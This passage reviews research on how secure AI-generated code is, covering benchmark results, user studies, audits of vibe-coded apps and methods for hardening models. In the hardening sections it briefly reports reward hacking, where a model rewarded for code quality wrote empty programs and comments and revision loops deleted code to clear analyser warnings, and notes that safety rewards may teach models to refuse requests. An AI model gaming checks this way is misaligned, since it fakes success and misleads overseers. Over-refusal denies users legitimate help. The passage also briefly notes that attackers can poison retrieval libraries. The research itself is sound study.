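Wu and colleagues reran four of the agents with one extra sentence in each task, asking for code that met the requirements and was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's functional-and-secure rate rose from 24.7 to 46.2 per cent, and Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 gained about 16 points each. The code worked about as often as before.

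Even with a general reminder to write secure code, 47 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's working programs were vulnerable, and the reminder improved DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by only 1.1 points. The improvement depended on the type of flaw. The three agents that benefited reached about 50 per cent on deserialisation, file paths and memory errors, but stayed near zero on information exposure and server-side request forgery. A general request for security does not specify which files or data are private.

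Wu and colleagues take the remaining failures as a sign that the models lack knowledge of secure coding. That may be part of the reason, but the experiment cannot distinguish missing knowledge from a failure to apply it. Models that score well on quizzes about secure coding rules still break them.

### Why the rates differ

Kadam tested the same model, Claude Opus 5.5, in several ways. On CWEval, 74.9 per cent of its programs worked and withstood the attacks, compared with 58.5 per cent on BaxBench. On a set of 470 Python tasks, an analyser found at least one security problem in 42.7 per cent of its programs.

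Part of the difference comes from the tasks. A CWEval program is one short function, while a BaxBench server has to run, answer every kind of request correctly and resist attacks on all of them.

How a study treats broken programs can even reverse its result. Counting a program that does nothing as secure rewards models for failing, but looking only at working programs is also misleading. When Patir and colleagues asked GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini to criticise and revise its CWEval answers, the secure share of its working programs rose from 71.3 to 95.8 per cent. But many programs stopped working, and the share of all programs that were both working and secure fell from 60.5 to 57.1 per cent.

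The number of attempts matters as well. Suppose a model makes n attempts at a task and s of them are both working and secure. If somebody picks k of the attempts at random, the chance that at least one is good is:

secure-pass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If three of ten attempts are good, secure-pass@1 is 30 per cent. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 21 of those choices contain only bad ones, so secure-pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92 per cent. Secure-pass@5 is useful only to someone who can tell which of the five programs is good. Vibe coders can't tell this, so secure-pass@1 is the relevant rate for them.

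Contamination, where a model has seen the test material during training, usually inflates scores, but in security tests it can also lower them. The experts on Wu's team examined 120 failed attempts and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including its vulnerability. A model that had memorised the repaired version would score higher.

The 35 Java vulnerabilities provide a rough check on the effect of memory, because they came from companies' own code and the models are less likely to have seen them. Five of the six agents did worse on these than on the whole benchmark, but Claude Fable 5 did better, scoring 34 per cent. The Java tasks also contain more of the flaws that agents rarely avoid, so it is unclear how much the models' memory affected the results in either direction.

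### Do stronger models write safer code?

In 2025 Veracode, which sells code-scanning software, gave more than 100 models 80 short coding tasks, each of which could be completed in a safe or an unsafe way. According to Veracode's own analyser, the models' code was safe 55 per cent of the time. In a later round, the figure was 56 per cent, although models had become much better at programming by then.

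Companies that sell code-checking tools, such as Veracode and Checkmarx, stand to gain if customers distrust AI-written code. Checkmarx funded a study of the subject in July 2026.

Kadam compared thirteen models and reached a different conclusion. The table shows the range, within each group, of how often the code was both functional and secure on a single attempt when the prompt did not ask for security.

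| Models | CWEval | BaxBench |
|---|---|---|
| Three closed models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon) | 72.8–74.9% | 56.2–58.5% |
| Seven leading open-weight models | 56.7–69.4% | 40.4–52.5% |
| Three smaller open-weight models | 45.0–49.5% | 26.4–33.0% |

The models' scores on recent programming contests correlated strongly with these rates, at 0.95 for CWEval and 0.97 for BaxBench, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

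Much of the disagreement comes from what each side counts. In Kadam's table, a program succeeds only if it both works and is secure, so a model that writes more working programs will score higher even if those programs are no more likely to be secure. If half of every model's working programs are vulnerable, a model whose programs work 40 per cent of the time will score 20 per cent, and one whose programs work 90 per cent of the time will score 45 per cent.

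Kadam also counts security warnings whether or not the code works. Stronger models had fewer warnings per thousand lines, with 3.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 5.1 for the much weaker gpt-oss-120b. But the share of programs with at least one warning was almost the same, at 42.7 and 44.9 per cent. A model can reduce its warnings per line by writing longer programs. The share of programs with a warning is closer to what Veracode measures, which is also nearly flat.

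Patir and colleagues provide better evidence that the code itself becomes safer, because they attacked the programs and reported results for the working ones separately. On BaxBench, 30 per cent of Qwen2.5-14B's working backends were secure, compared with 65 per cent for the stronger GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. This comparison is rough because only about 50 of Qwen2.5-14B's backends worked. The difference on CWEval was smaller.

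The advantage largely disappears among the leading models on harder tasks. In the Last Secure Code Benchmark, Kimi K3 produced the most working programs and the highest share of vulnerable ones. The other five agents had almost the same share of vulnerable programs, although one was much worse at producing working code.

A user who moves from a weak model to a strong one is therefore more likely to get a program that both works and resists attack. On short tasks and ordinary web backends, the strong model's working programs are probably also safer than the weak model's. There is little evidence that choosing one of the best models over another makes much difference to the security of working code.

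Newer models still write working code much more often than secure code. Kadam used SusVibes to test the leading open-weight models and three closed models released after those Wu and colleagues tested: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model's pass rate was 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests. Neither Kadam nor Wu and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest models at the start of December 2026.

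## Developers who use assistants and AI-written code in real projects

Benchmarks test code exactly as the model wrote it. In practice, a developer can edit that code, reject it, ask for a security check or accept it without reading it. To find out what ends up in finished programs, researchers have watched people work with assistants and searched public projects for AI-written code.

### Experiments with and without an assistant

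In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, five short programming tasks that are easy to get wrong. They randomly assigned 33 to work with OpenAI's Codex in a side window and 14 to work without it. Everyone had up to two hours and could search the web. The table shows the share of people in each group whose answer was secure.

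| Task | With assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a SQL table (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

The assisted group did worse on four of the five tasks, but each person in the smaller, unassisted group accounts for 7 percentage points, so a few people could change some of the results. Perry and colleagues write that on the SQL task, 36 per cent of the assisted group and 7 per cent of the unassisted group wrote code vulnerable to SQL injection, a statistically significant difference. However, their table gives 21 per cent for the unassisted group, or three people instead of one, and only that figure fits the rest of the table. With three people, the difference could easily be due to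 chance.

In an analysis that combined the tasks and adjusted for experience and security training, the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with the assistant as without it. If the assistant made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time, just above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

On every task, assisted participants rated their answers as more secure, on average, than unassisted participants rated theirs. Within the assisted group, people with insecure answers trusted the assistant more. On the folder task, their average trust score was 4.0, compared with 1.5 for those who got it right. One participant, unsure about a rule for encryption keys, said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now". Trust may have made people careless, or people who knew less about security may have trusted the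 assistant more and made more mistakes.

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) found a much smaller effect. They gave 58 people, nearly all students, two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list program in C. Half received suggestions from a Codex model as they typed. Three of the researchers then read every submission together, looking mainly for memory errors.

Sandoval and colleagues also asked a different statistical question. Perry and colleagues tested whether the two groups differed. Sandoval and colleagues used a non-inferiority test, a method from medical trials, to see whether they could rule out an increase in bugs above a chosen margin. They chose 10 per cent:

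the assistant passes if the data rule out: assisted bug rate > 1.10 × unassisted bug rate

If the unassisted students made 10 serious bugs per 1,000 lines, the assistant would pass the test only if the data showed that the assisted students made fewer than 11. It passed, and Sandoval and colleagues concluded that it introduced no new security risks, but the test supports only the weaker claim that any increase was probably below 10 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that this margin is a convention and that other organisations might choose a different one.

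Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. In Perry and colleagues' experiment, the only C task was also the only one where the assistant did no obvious harm. Nobody pasted its output unchanged on that task, partly because Codex often answered in JavaScript. On the SQL task, participants without security experience copied about a quarter of its outputs. The tasks in other languages also required outside knowledge, such as which encryption library is safe or how a file path can lead out of its folder. The shopping list mostly required careful handling of memory, and the students had two weeks and functional tests. The experiments differed in too many ways for the results to show which difference mattered most.

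### Professionals with a newer assistant

Both experiments used Codex, which is now very old. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, tested 44 professional developers with GitHub Copilot running on GPT-4o. Each developer did one Java task with Copilot and one without. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to get a user's permission through Google's login system and count the unread messages in their Gmail inbox.

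Every developer produced a working program for the first task. On the second, 20 of the 22 developers with Copilot did so, compared with 10 of the 22 without it. The second task took an average of 23 minutes with Copilot and 62 minutes without it.

No program in either group was fully secure. For example, none of the 44 encrypted connections checked that the server's certificate belonged to the intended server, so an attacker with a valid certificate for another site could have intercepted the traffic. The counts of individual mistakes were also close, so there was little sign of even a partial improvement with Copilot. On the connection task, 18 of 22 developers with Copilot and 19 of 22 without it used an outdated version of the encryption protocol or left the version unspecified.

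Copilot still changed the practical outcome, because it doubled the number of working Gmail programs. Ten more working programs with the same flaws could expose people's email, which programs that don't run can't do.

The developers knew the researchers would judge security, but only two raised it with Copilot unprompted. Mousavi and colleagues later added a request for a security review to 38 of the saved conversations. Copilot then corrected 13 of 14 mistakes with the protocol version, but only 42 per cent of the missing certificate checks. It did not mention three of the flaws that every Gmail program shared. Developers recognised that their own program was insecure in 3 of 44 cases with Copilot and 8 of 44 without it. That difference is in the same direction as Perry and colleagues' finding about confidence, but is not statistically significant.

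Mousavi and colleagues also describe an experiment by Asare and colleagues, in which 25 people wrote C programs with and without Copilot. Copilot improved security on the more complex problem but made no significant difference on the simpler one.

### When an agent does the work

None of these participants had a coding agent. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports that there are few studies of coding agents and that their results are mixed. In one of them, by Becker and colleagues, developers believed that the AI code editor Cursor had cut their working time by 20 per cent, but Cursor had increased it by 19 per cent. Developers' impressions of their own work with AI are therefore poor evidence about speed, and probably about security too.

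*SWE-chat* (2026) covers real users' sessions with coding agents. In 41 per cent of cases, the agent wrote more than 99 per cent of the code that the user committed (saved to the project's history). Agents such as Claude Code asked the user a clarifying question in only 3 per cent of turns. In such sessions, the user influences security mainly through the wording of the request.

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, tested how much the wording of a request affects the security of the code. They took 70 vulnerabilities that agents had introduced into real applications, restored each project to its earlier state and asked a new agent for the same feature. Given a short request like one a non-expert might write, an agent running GPT-5.6 Terra reintroduced the vulnerability in 25.7 per cent of runs. The rate was 11.0 per cent when the request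 also said the code should be ready for production, and 45.7 per cent when the request contained detailed technical instructions.

Deng and colleagues think the agent followed the detailed instructions more literally and used less of its own judgement. They wrote all the requests themselves, so the experiment does not show that real professionals get worse code from agents than beginners do. A professional might also have included the missing safeguard in the instructions.

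### AI-written files on GitHub

Experiments like these involve a few dozen people and artificial tasks. Public projects offer far more code, but source files are usually not labeled by who or what wrote them. Researchers have to infer this from clues, and their choice of clues affects the rate they measure.

Fu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, used developers' own statements to identify AI-written code. They searched GitHub for phrases such as "by GitHub Copilot", read the results, and kept 733 Python and JavaScript files whose comments or project descriptions credited an AI tool. The tool was Copilot for 672 of the files. They ran two static analysers on each file and removed false alarms by hand. They found at least one weakness in 29.5 per cent of the Python files and 24.2 per cent of the JavaScript files. The weaknesses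 belonged to 43 types, and the most common included weak random numbers and cross-site scripting.

If a project's description credited Copilot with everything, Fu and colleagues counted every file as AI-written, including any that a person had written or corrected. This pulls the measured rate of security weaknesses towards the rate for human code, which could be higher or lower. People who announce that Copilot wrote their program are also unusual. Most of the projects were small and little known, and their developers may have been less careful than a company would be, which would push the rate up.

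Flaws that the analysers missed lower Fu and colleagues' figure, and removing false alarms by hand does not correct for this. CodeQL, one of the analysers they used, caught only 34 per cent of the vulnerable programs in another set when Firouzi and Ghafari compared its results with human judgements.

*Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) cites a larger analysis by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI tools. They found a detectable weakness in 12.1 per cent of the files, with the highest rates in Python. This is less than half the rate Fu and colleagues found, but differences in the files, analysers or rules used could explain the gap. Schreiber and Tippe's sample leaves out AI-written code that nobody attributed to a tool, and people may have introduced some of the weaknesses by editing the files later.

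### Vibe-coded applications on the public internet

Deng and colleagues looked for whole applications that agents had built. Claude Code and Lovable, a service that builds websites from descriptions, leave traces in a project, such as a settings folder or a line in the commit message naming the tool. The researchers found 74,800 projects with such traces and kept those where an agent made the first commit and at least 90 per cent of both the commits and the lines of code had an AI marker. After they removed trivial, oversized and purely educational projects, 9,041 applications remained. A typical one had about 8,000 lines of code, and its development lasted eight days.

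The researchers then drew a random sample of 200 web applications running on the public internet. AI agents examined each one, using four combinations of agent and security instructions, and another agent tried to confirm the reported flaws with harmless attacks. Two of the researchers checked the remaining reports and accepted a flaw only if both judged it exploitable. This process reduced 11,150 reports to 1,186 vulnerabilities. Of the 200 applications, 182 (91 per cent) had at least one vulnerability, and the researchers rated about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities high or critical.

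The most common type of vulnerability was a failure to check whether a user was allowed to see or do something. In one application, the agent had written a login page with a note to add the password check later. Nobody added the check, so anyone could log in by entering a registered email address. More than half of the vulnerabilities broke a security rule that the user had not mentioned in the request.

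The 90 per cent rule makes it fairly certain that agents wrote most of this code, although a person could edit a file by hand and let the agent commit it. The rule also excludes people who rewrote more than a small part of the agent's work or removed the markers, so the sample over-represents people who left almost everything to the agent. The 91 per cent figure is probably too high for AI-assisted programming in general, but may be about right for vibe coding with these two tools.

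### Tracing known vulnerabilities back to AI tools

A research group at Georgia Tech looks for reported vulnerabilities that were introduced with AI tools. According to the university's *Bad Vibes*, the group's software collects public security notices, finds the faulty code and searches the project's history for the commit that introduced it. The software flags the case if that commit has an AI tool's signature, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address. The group had confirmed 74 cases by the end of March 2026, 14 of them critical.

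This is an undercount, because the method misses every case where somebody removed the signature. The method also works best when it can trace back from a repair, and Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* had a repair for only 24 per cent of the 46,831 notices it covered. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, estimated in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the real number was five to ten times higher, or roughly 370 to 740. Zhao bases this on projects like OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that has more than 300 security notices and appears to be largely vibe-coded. The group could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 of its cases.

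The count may also include flaws that people wrote, because a signature shows only that a tool took part in a commit. The counts for individual tools are even less reliable. Claude Code and Copilot account for most of the cases, and Zhao says this is partly because they leave the clearest signatures.

The count has grown quickly. The group found about 18 cases from 2025, and InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* gives 6 for January 2026, 15 for February and 35 for March. Over the same period, developers were using agents for more of their work and people were using AI to search for flaws in all kinds of software, so the increase does not show that AI-written code became more dangerous. More than a quarter of the 74 cases came from OpenClaw alone.

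The group also does not know who or what wrote the code in the other cases, as Zhao points out, so dividing 74 by the total number of notices would not show that AI causes very few vulnerabilities.

### Comparing AI code with human code

None of these counts includes a comparison with what people would have written instead. Deng and colleagues did not examine any human-written applications, and four AI audits and a manual check might find a vulnerability in most small web applications, whoever built them.

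Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated*, reviewed earlier comparisons and found that they contradict one another about whether human-written or LLM-generated code is safer. Many also gave people and models different tasks. Cotroneo and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 samples, but gave the models a description and an opening line taken from the finished human code. Licorish and colleagues gave both sides the same instructions for 72 tasks, but a single person wrote all the human solutions.

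Egli and Balebako propose that researchers give people and models identical instructions, run their code in identical conditions, and compare the model with people of similar skill. Matching skill matters because a model could easily beat a beginner and lose to an expert. They also want researchers to test whether a program works before judging its security. They built software for such comparisons and ran it on 13 exercises to test the method, not to determine whether people or models write safer code.

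In Mousavi and colleagues' study, developers with more programming experience were significantly more likely to get the Gmail program working. Only 10 of 22 did so without Copilot, and they were probably stronger programmers than the 20 who did so with it. Looking only at working programs, as the last rule requires, would therefore compare the best of one group with nearly all of the other. Researchers can avoid this by also reporting the functional-and-secure rate.

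Choosing tasks by their outcome causes a similar bias. In the earlier experiment where Copilot repeated a known human mistake about a third of the time, the researchers tested only places where a person had already made a mistake. The human failure rate was therefore 100 per cent by design, and Copilot's could not have been higher. If the researchers had collected Copilot's mistakes and asked people to write the same code, the people would have looked better.

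The number of vulnerabilities also depends on how much code is written. In Deng and colleagues' sample, the smallest applications had 0.85 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines and the largest had 0.22, but the largest had almost six times as many vulnerabilities per application, so which group looks safer depends on the measure. If a developer with an agent writes three times as much code with half as many flaws per line, the total number of flaws rises by 50 per cent.

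Review is harder to equalise because much of the human code in established projects has been checked and repaired for years, whereas a vibe-coded application may be a week old. A comparison between them measures the effect of review and age as well as who wrote the code. It may still help an organisation decide whether to put unreviewed agent code into its product, but it does not show that a model is a worse programmer than a person.

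*SWE-chat* provides the closest thing to a direct comparison in everyday work. Vibe-coded commits drew warnings from the analyser Semgrep at about 3.8 times the rate of commits that people wrote alone, and 3.2 times the rate of those that people and agents wrote together. These figures imply that the rate for joint work was only about 1.2 times the rate for people alone, which fits the idea that human involvement makes a large difference. But people choose which tasks to hand over, and having an agent build a new website creates more opportunities for warnings than correcting a line by hand. Semgrep is also unreliable. Firouzi and Ghafari found that it missed 46 per cent of vulnerable programs and that 48 per cent of its warnings were wrong.

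There is enough evidence to say that code from AI tools often contains serious vulnerabilities when nobody reviews it, and that people who use these tools often miss them. There is also some evidence that an assistant can make inexperienced programmers' code less secure on certain tasks, but it comes from a 2022 model. These studies do not establish that AI code is generally worse than human code, or that it is just as safe. Mousavi and colleagues found no significant difference in security, but with 22 people in each group they could have missed a fairly large one.

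## Methods for making models write safer code

Developers often miss the flaws in code they get from a model, so many researchers try to make the model write fewer of them, which they call hardening. Patir and colleagues sort these methods by when each one acts. They point out that the timing limits the information a method can use, because advice and examples are available before any code exists, but a failed test is available only afterwards.

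### Instructions and retrieved examples

Adding advice to the prompt is the easiest method and works with closed models, but its effect is hard to predict. Kadam added an instruction naming the quality wanted, such as security, and had four models answer once. On CWEval, the share of answers that were both functional and secure rose by 11.4 percentage points for Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 31B and fell by 1.0 to 8.8 points for the other three.

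Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SecureForge*, automated the search for better advice. First, a language model wrote ordinary programming tasks around 25 common weaknesses, and the researchers kept the tasks where the target model's code drew a warning from the analyser Semgrep. They then reworded each task many times to find other requests that caused trouble. If the model fails on the current wording x with probability f(x), the search moves to a new wording x′ with probability:

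min(1, f(x′) / f(x))

The search has a 50 per cent chance of accepting a rewording that halves the failure rate. It tries varied requests but spends most of its time on those that cause failures, and it produced 80,000 requests. GPT-5.4 then studied the failures and repeatedly rewrote the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before every user's request. An optimiser kept the versions that led to the fewest warnings.

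The new system prompts cut the rate of flagged programs by up to 48 per cent across ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the code passed its functional tests about as often as before. When the researchers asked for secure code and named the weakness to avoid, 23 per cent of programs were still flagged. Ordinary users would probably see a lower rate, because the researchers chose tasks that models had already failed.

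The main weakness of the experiment is that Semgrep both guided the search and scored the result. Firouzi and Ghafari found that Semgrep misses nearly half of vulnerable programs, so the new prompts may partly have led models to avoid the patterns it detects. Einstein and colleagues also tested only Python code that a model wrote in a single reply.

The other way to add advice is retrieval, in which a program searches a library of safe examples or rules for those closest to the request and puts them in the prompt. SecCoder retrieves whole examples. A later system, RESCUE, retrieves short guidelines and trimmed examples instead. Its developers found that whole examples did not significantly raise the share of secure, working code. In Kadam's tests on CWEval, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 74.8 per cent with retrieved advice and four attempts per task, and 74.9 per cent with a plain request and one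 attempt. An attacker who can add to the library can plant bad advice in it.

### Learned prefixes and fine-tuning

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers before processing it. SVEN, a method Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev published in 2023, learns such lists directly instead of deriving them from words. It adds them in front of the prompt as a prefix, without changing the model's weights. It learns two prefixes, one that steers the model towards secure code and one that steers it towards vulnerable code.

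He and Vechev trained the prefixes on pairs of programs from before and after a security repair. The repaired programs go with the secure prefix and the unrepaired ones with the vulnerable prefix. The loss has three parts, with a and b as adjustable weights:

total loss = L₁ + a × L₂ + b × L₃

L₁ = −Σ log P(token | prefix), over the changed tokens

L₂ = −Σ log [P(token | prefix) / (P(token | prefix) + P(token | opposite prefix))], over the changed tokens

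L₃ = Σ KL(predictions with the prefix ‖ predictions without it), over the unchanged tokens

Every probability also depends on the earlier tokens in the program. L₁ is the usual prediction loss. L₂ trains the two prefixes to give different probabilities to the same token. Suppose a repair replaced an apostrophe in a database query with a question mark. If both prefixes give the question mark a probability of 0.8, the fraction in L₂ is 1/2 and the loss is 1 bit. If the vulnerable prefix gives it only 0.2 and the other still gives it 0.8, the fraction is 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.32 bits.

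L₃ uses the KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. L₃ keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones wherever the repair left the code unchanged. A repair may alter five tokens in a function of 300. If the loss treated all 300 alike, those five would barely affect it, and the prefix would mostly learn the coding patterns of the projects in the training data. He and Vechev therefore apply L₁ and L₂ only to the changed tokens, where the security training is needed, and use L₃ to preserve the model's general ability to program.

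They reported that the secure prefix raised the share of secure code from 59.1 to 92.3 per cent for CodeGen with 2.7 billion weights, as measured with CodeQL. The prefix also reduced correctness somewhat. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model solved 14.0 per cent of HumanEval problems on the first attempt without the prefix and 11.7 per cent with it.

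Lee and colleagues compared SVEN with six other lightweight training methods, using the Python files they had cleaned of analyser warnings. Prompt-tuning, which adds learned numbers only at the model's input, worked best. It raised the share of secure code from CodeGen2 16B from 67.3 to 80.9 per cent, and a higher sampling temperature raised it further to 87.7 per cent. Lee and colleagues think more random sampling let the model produce secure patterns that were rare in its original training data.

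Prompt-tuning and prefix-tuning together cut SQL injection and operating system command injection by 92 per cent, but were less effective against path traversal and hard-coded passwords. Injection flaws have a recognisable form, such as a query built by joining strings, but to prevent path traversal the model has to infer which folders a user may open.

SafeCoder, from 2024, changes the model itself. Its training mixed 465 security examples with ordinary instruction data so that the model would learn secure coding without losing other skills. Like SVEN, it applies the security loss only to changed code. For the vulnerable version, the loss on each changed token is −log(1 − p), where p is the token's probability, so the loss falls as the unsafe token becomes less likely.

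To save memory, SafeCoder uses LoRA, a method that leaves each large table of weights W fixed and learns a small correction to it:

new weights = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds almost 17 million numbers, while B and A can have just 16 columns and 16 rows respectively and hold only 131,072 between them. With SafeCoder, 89.0 per cent of the programs CodeLlama-7B wrote for SafeCoder's own security tasks passed CodeQL. SafeCoder depends on real repairs, clean examples of which are scarce.

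### Preference pairs

ProSec manufactures its training examples. It gives a model requests built around known types of weakness, collects the vulnerable code that results, and produces a repaired version of each program. The model then trains on pairs in which the repaired program is the preferred answer. One widely used loss for such pairs is direct preference optimisation:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(safe) / π₀(safe)) − log(π(unsafe) / π₀(unsafe))])

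Here π is a program's probability under the model being trained, π₀ is its probability under the original model, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when training raises the safe program's probability relative to the unsafe one's.

Kadam used this loss to train Gemma 4 31B to prefer whichever of two working programs had fewer analyser warnings. With four attempts per task, 28.5 per cent of the trained model's programs had a security warning, compared with 35.6 per cent of the original model's. But the two models scored almost the same on CWEval, which tests programs by attacking them (54.8 and 55.4 per cent).

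The loss compares whole programs, although a safe program and an unsafe one may differ in only a few tokens. The developers of another method, LPO, found that ordinary preference training had little effect for this reason, so they limited the loss to tokens that matter for security. Synthetic pairs also cover only the weaknesses that somebody thought to provoke.

### Reinforcement learning with security rewards

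In reinforcement learning, the model writes programs, a checker gives each one a reward, and training makes the better ones more likely. GRPO, a common method, has the model write several programs for the same task and compares each with the rest:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If one of four programs earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful program then has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58, so training makes the model more likely to write the successful program and less likely to write the others. If all four fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them, which is a problem for flaws that it almost never avoids.

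PurpCode teaches a model explicit safety rules, then uses reinforcement learning to make it reason with them. The resulting model wrote some of the least secure code of the ten models that Patir and colleagues compared. They warn that rewarding safe behaviour may teach a model to refuse requests, which is a different skill from writing secure programs.

The choice of reward strongly affects what a model learns. During the development of one method, REAL, a model rewarded only for code quality learned to write empty programs and comments. Kadam therefore rewarded Gemma 4 31B for code that passed its tests and drew no warnings. This reduced the share of programs with a security warning to 27.7 per cent, slightly lower than with preference training, but CWEval scores again barely changed.

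Attacks would make a better reward than warnings, but few training tasks come with reliable attacks. In *AuraForge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built 679 tasks that do, using security repairs from 344 real projects. They deleted a feature from each project and described it without mentioning the flaw. They then had a language model write attacks, and kept a set of attacks only if at least one succeeded against the vulnerable code and failed against the repaired version.

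They compared these attacks with security tests written by the projects' own programmers. Both caught more than 98 per cent of vulnerable solutions, but the programmers' tests also rejected 16.7 per cent of secure solutions, compared with 2.8 per cent for the attacks. The programmers' tests rejected secure solutions mostly because they required some detail of the original repair. A model that trains on overly strict tests learns to imitate one particular repair.

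Wang and colleagues then used supervised learning to train the small model Qwen3.5-4B on solutions by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash that had passed both the functional tests and the attacks. On SusVibes, the share of tasks for which the small model wrote working and secure code rose from 2.1 to 5.9 per cent, or from four to eleven of 186 tasks. Most of the gain came from writing more working code, as the share of working solutions that were secure rose only from about 16 to 21 per cent. Wang and colleagues leave reinforcement learning with the same tests to future work.

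### Blocking tokens during generation

Constrained decoding changes neither the prompt nor the weights. It alters the token probabilities as the model writes. Suppose a model has written `query = "SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = ` and a rule forbids an apostrophe at this point, because an apostrophe would begin an unsafe join. (The numbers are invented.)

| Next token | Model's probability | After blocking |
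|---|---|---|
| `?` (placeholder) | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| `:` (start of a named placeholder) | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| `'` (start of an unsafe join) | 0.30 | 0 |

The decoder sets the apostrophe's probability to zero and divides the others by 0.7 so that they add up to 1. The model therefore can't output the apostrophe at any temperature.

A rule this simple would block harmless apostrophes, such as those in `WHERE status = 'active'`, where no outsider controls the value. It looks only at the next token, so it cannot tell safe uses from unsafe ones. A model that cannot use the apostrophe may also build an unsafe query another way, for instance by inserting the owner's name with Python's string formatting. The method suits rules about a particular function or setting better than rules about which users may see which data.

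Yanjun Fu and three colleagues wrote constraints for each of 91 programming tasks, based on the weakness each task might contain. They found that constraints, which need no extra training, could work better than SVEN's prefixes. But someone has to know the likely flaw in advance, and the constraints can damage the program. With one version of the method, the share of Llama3-8B's programs that worked on the first attempt fell from 82.2 to 72.2 per cent. Another team found faulty indentation, which can stop a Python program from running, in most of the constrained output from two other models, and had to correct it before testing the code.

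Customers generally cannot use constrained decoding on closed models, because it needs control over the token probabilities.

### Feedback on finished code

In a feedback loop, a model writes a program, receives the results of checks on it, and tries again. Scott Blyth and colleagues built a loop in which software marks a few analyser warnings in the code, starting with the most severe, and GPT-4o revises the code. The loop keeps a revision only if it does not lower a score based on both functional tests and warnings. Over ten rounds, the share of programs that the Python analyser Bandit flagged fell from 45.1 to 13.4 per cent, and the share that passed the functional tests rose from 36.7 to 46.6 per cent.

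The test condition is important because deleting code is an easy way to remove an analyser's warnings. AutoSafeCoder combines an analyser with fuzzing, which runs a program on many unusual inputs to try to make it crash. It reduced Bandit's warnings but lowered the pass rate on HumanEval from 90.9 to 87.8 per cent. In a study of another system, CORE, human reviewers rejected 55 per cent of the revisions that had passed CodeQL's checks.

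Repeated revision can make secure code less secure. When researchers repeatedly asked GPT-4o to "improve" ten secure programs, critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6 per cent after five rounds. In a separate experiment, adding an analyser to screen revisions increased the rate of hidden security damage from 12.5 to 20.8 per cent, because its rules did not detect when a revision removed a protective check.

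Failed tests can be better feedback than warnings if some of the tests simulate attacks. Kimi K3 corrected a real error in its configuration importer after running 33 checks, but none of them used a malicious archive, so no failed test prompted it to change the unsafe call. A second agent can also review the code, but the value of that review depends on how well models find flaws.

### Published defences under altered prompts

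In January 2026 Tessa and colleagues re-examined SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec. PromSec scans GPT-3.5's code with an analyser and rewrites the prompt until the analyser finds nothing wrong. The researchers changed the prompts without changing the task, for example by rewording comments informally, removing context, adding irrelevant code or adding comments that contradicted secure practice.

The researchers first used each method's original measure, which relied on static analysers. The share of SVEN's code rated secure fell from 93.7 per cent by as much as 13 points, and SafeCoder's fell from 89.0 to as low as 80.6 per cent. PromSec's rose from 88 per cent to between 90 and 98 per cent. The researchers suggest that it rose because confusing input triggered more rounds of repair, which removed more warnings.

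They then evaluated all three methods on Python tasks with executable tests for functionality and security. The table shows the share of expected programs that passed each check.

| Prompt and check | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, CodeQL finds no flaw | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Original prompt, passes the tests | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Contrary security comments, passes the tests | 1.3% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
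| Informal wording, passes the tests | 2.1% | 1.3% | 4.8% |

Running the code made far more difference than changing the prompts. Between 37 and 60 per cent of the expected programs did not work even with the original prompts, and CodeQL could not detect these failures. One task was to write a function that creates an encryption key. PromSec's program created a good key but never defined the function, so no other code could use it.

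Tessa and colleagues' main result is that 3.4 to 17.6 per cent of programs were secure and functional under the altered prompts. To count, a program had to pass all the analysers, GPT-4o's check and the tests. But several of these rates are higher than the rate for passing the tests alone, which should be impossible. For SVEN and SafeCoder, they nearly match the share of programs that GPT-4o by itself judged secure. The test results in the table are therefore safer to rely on.

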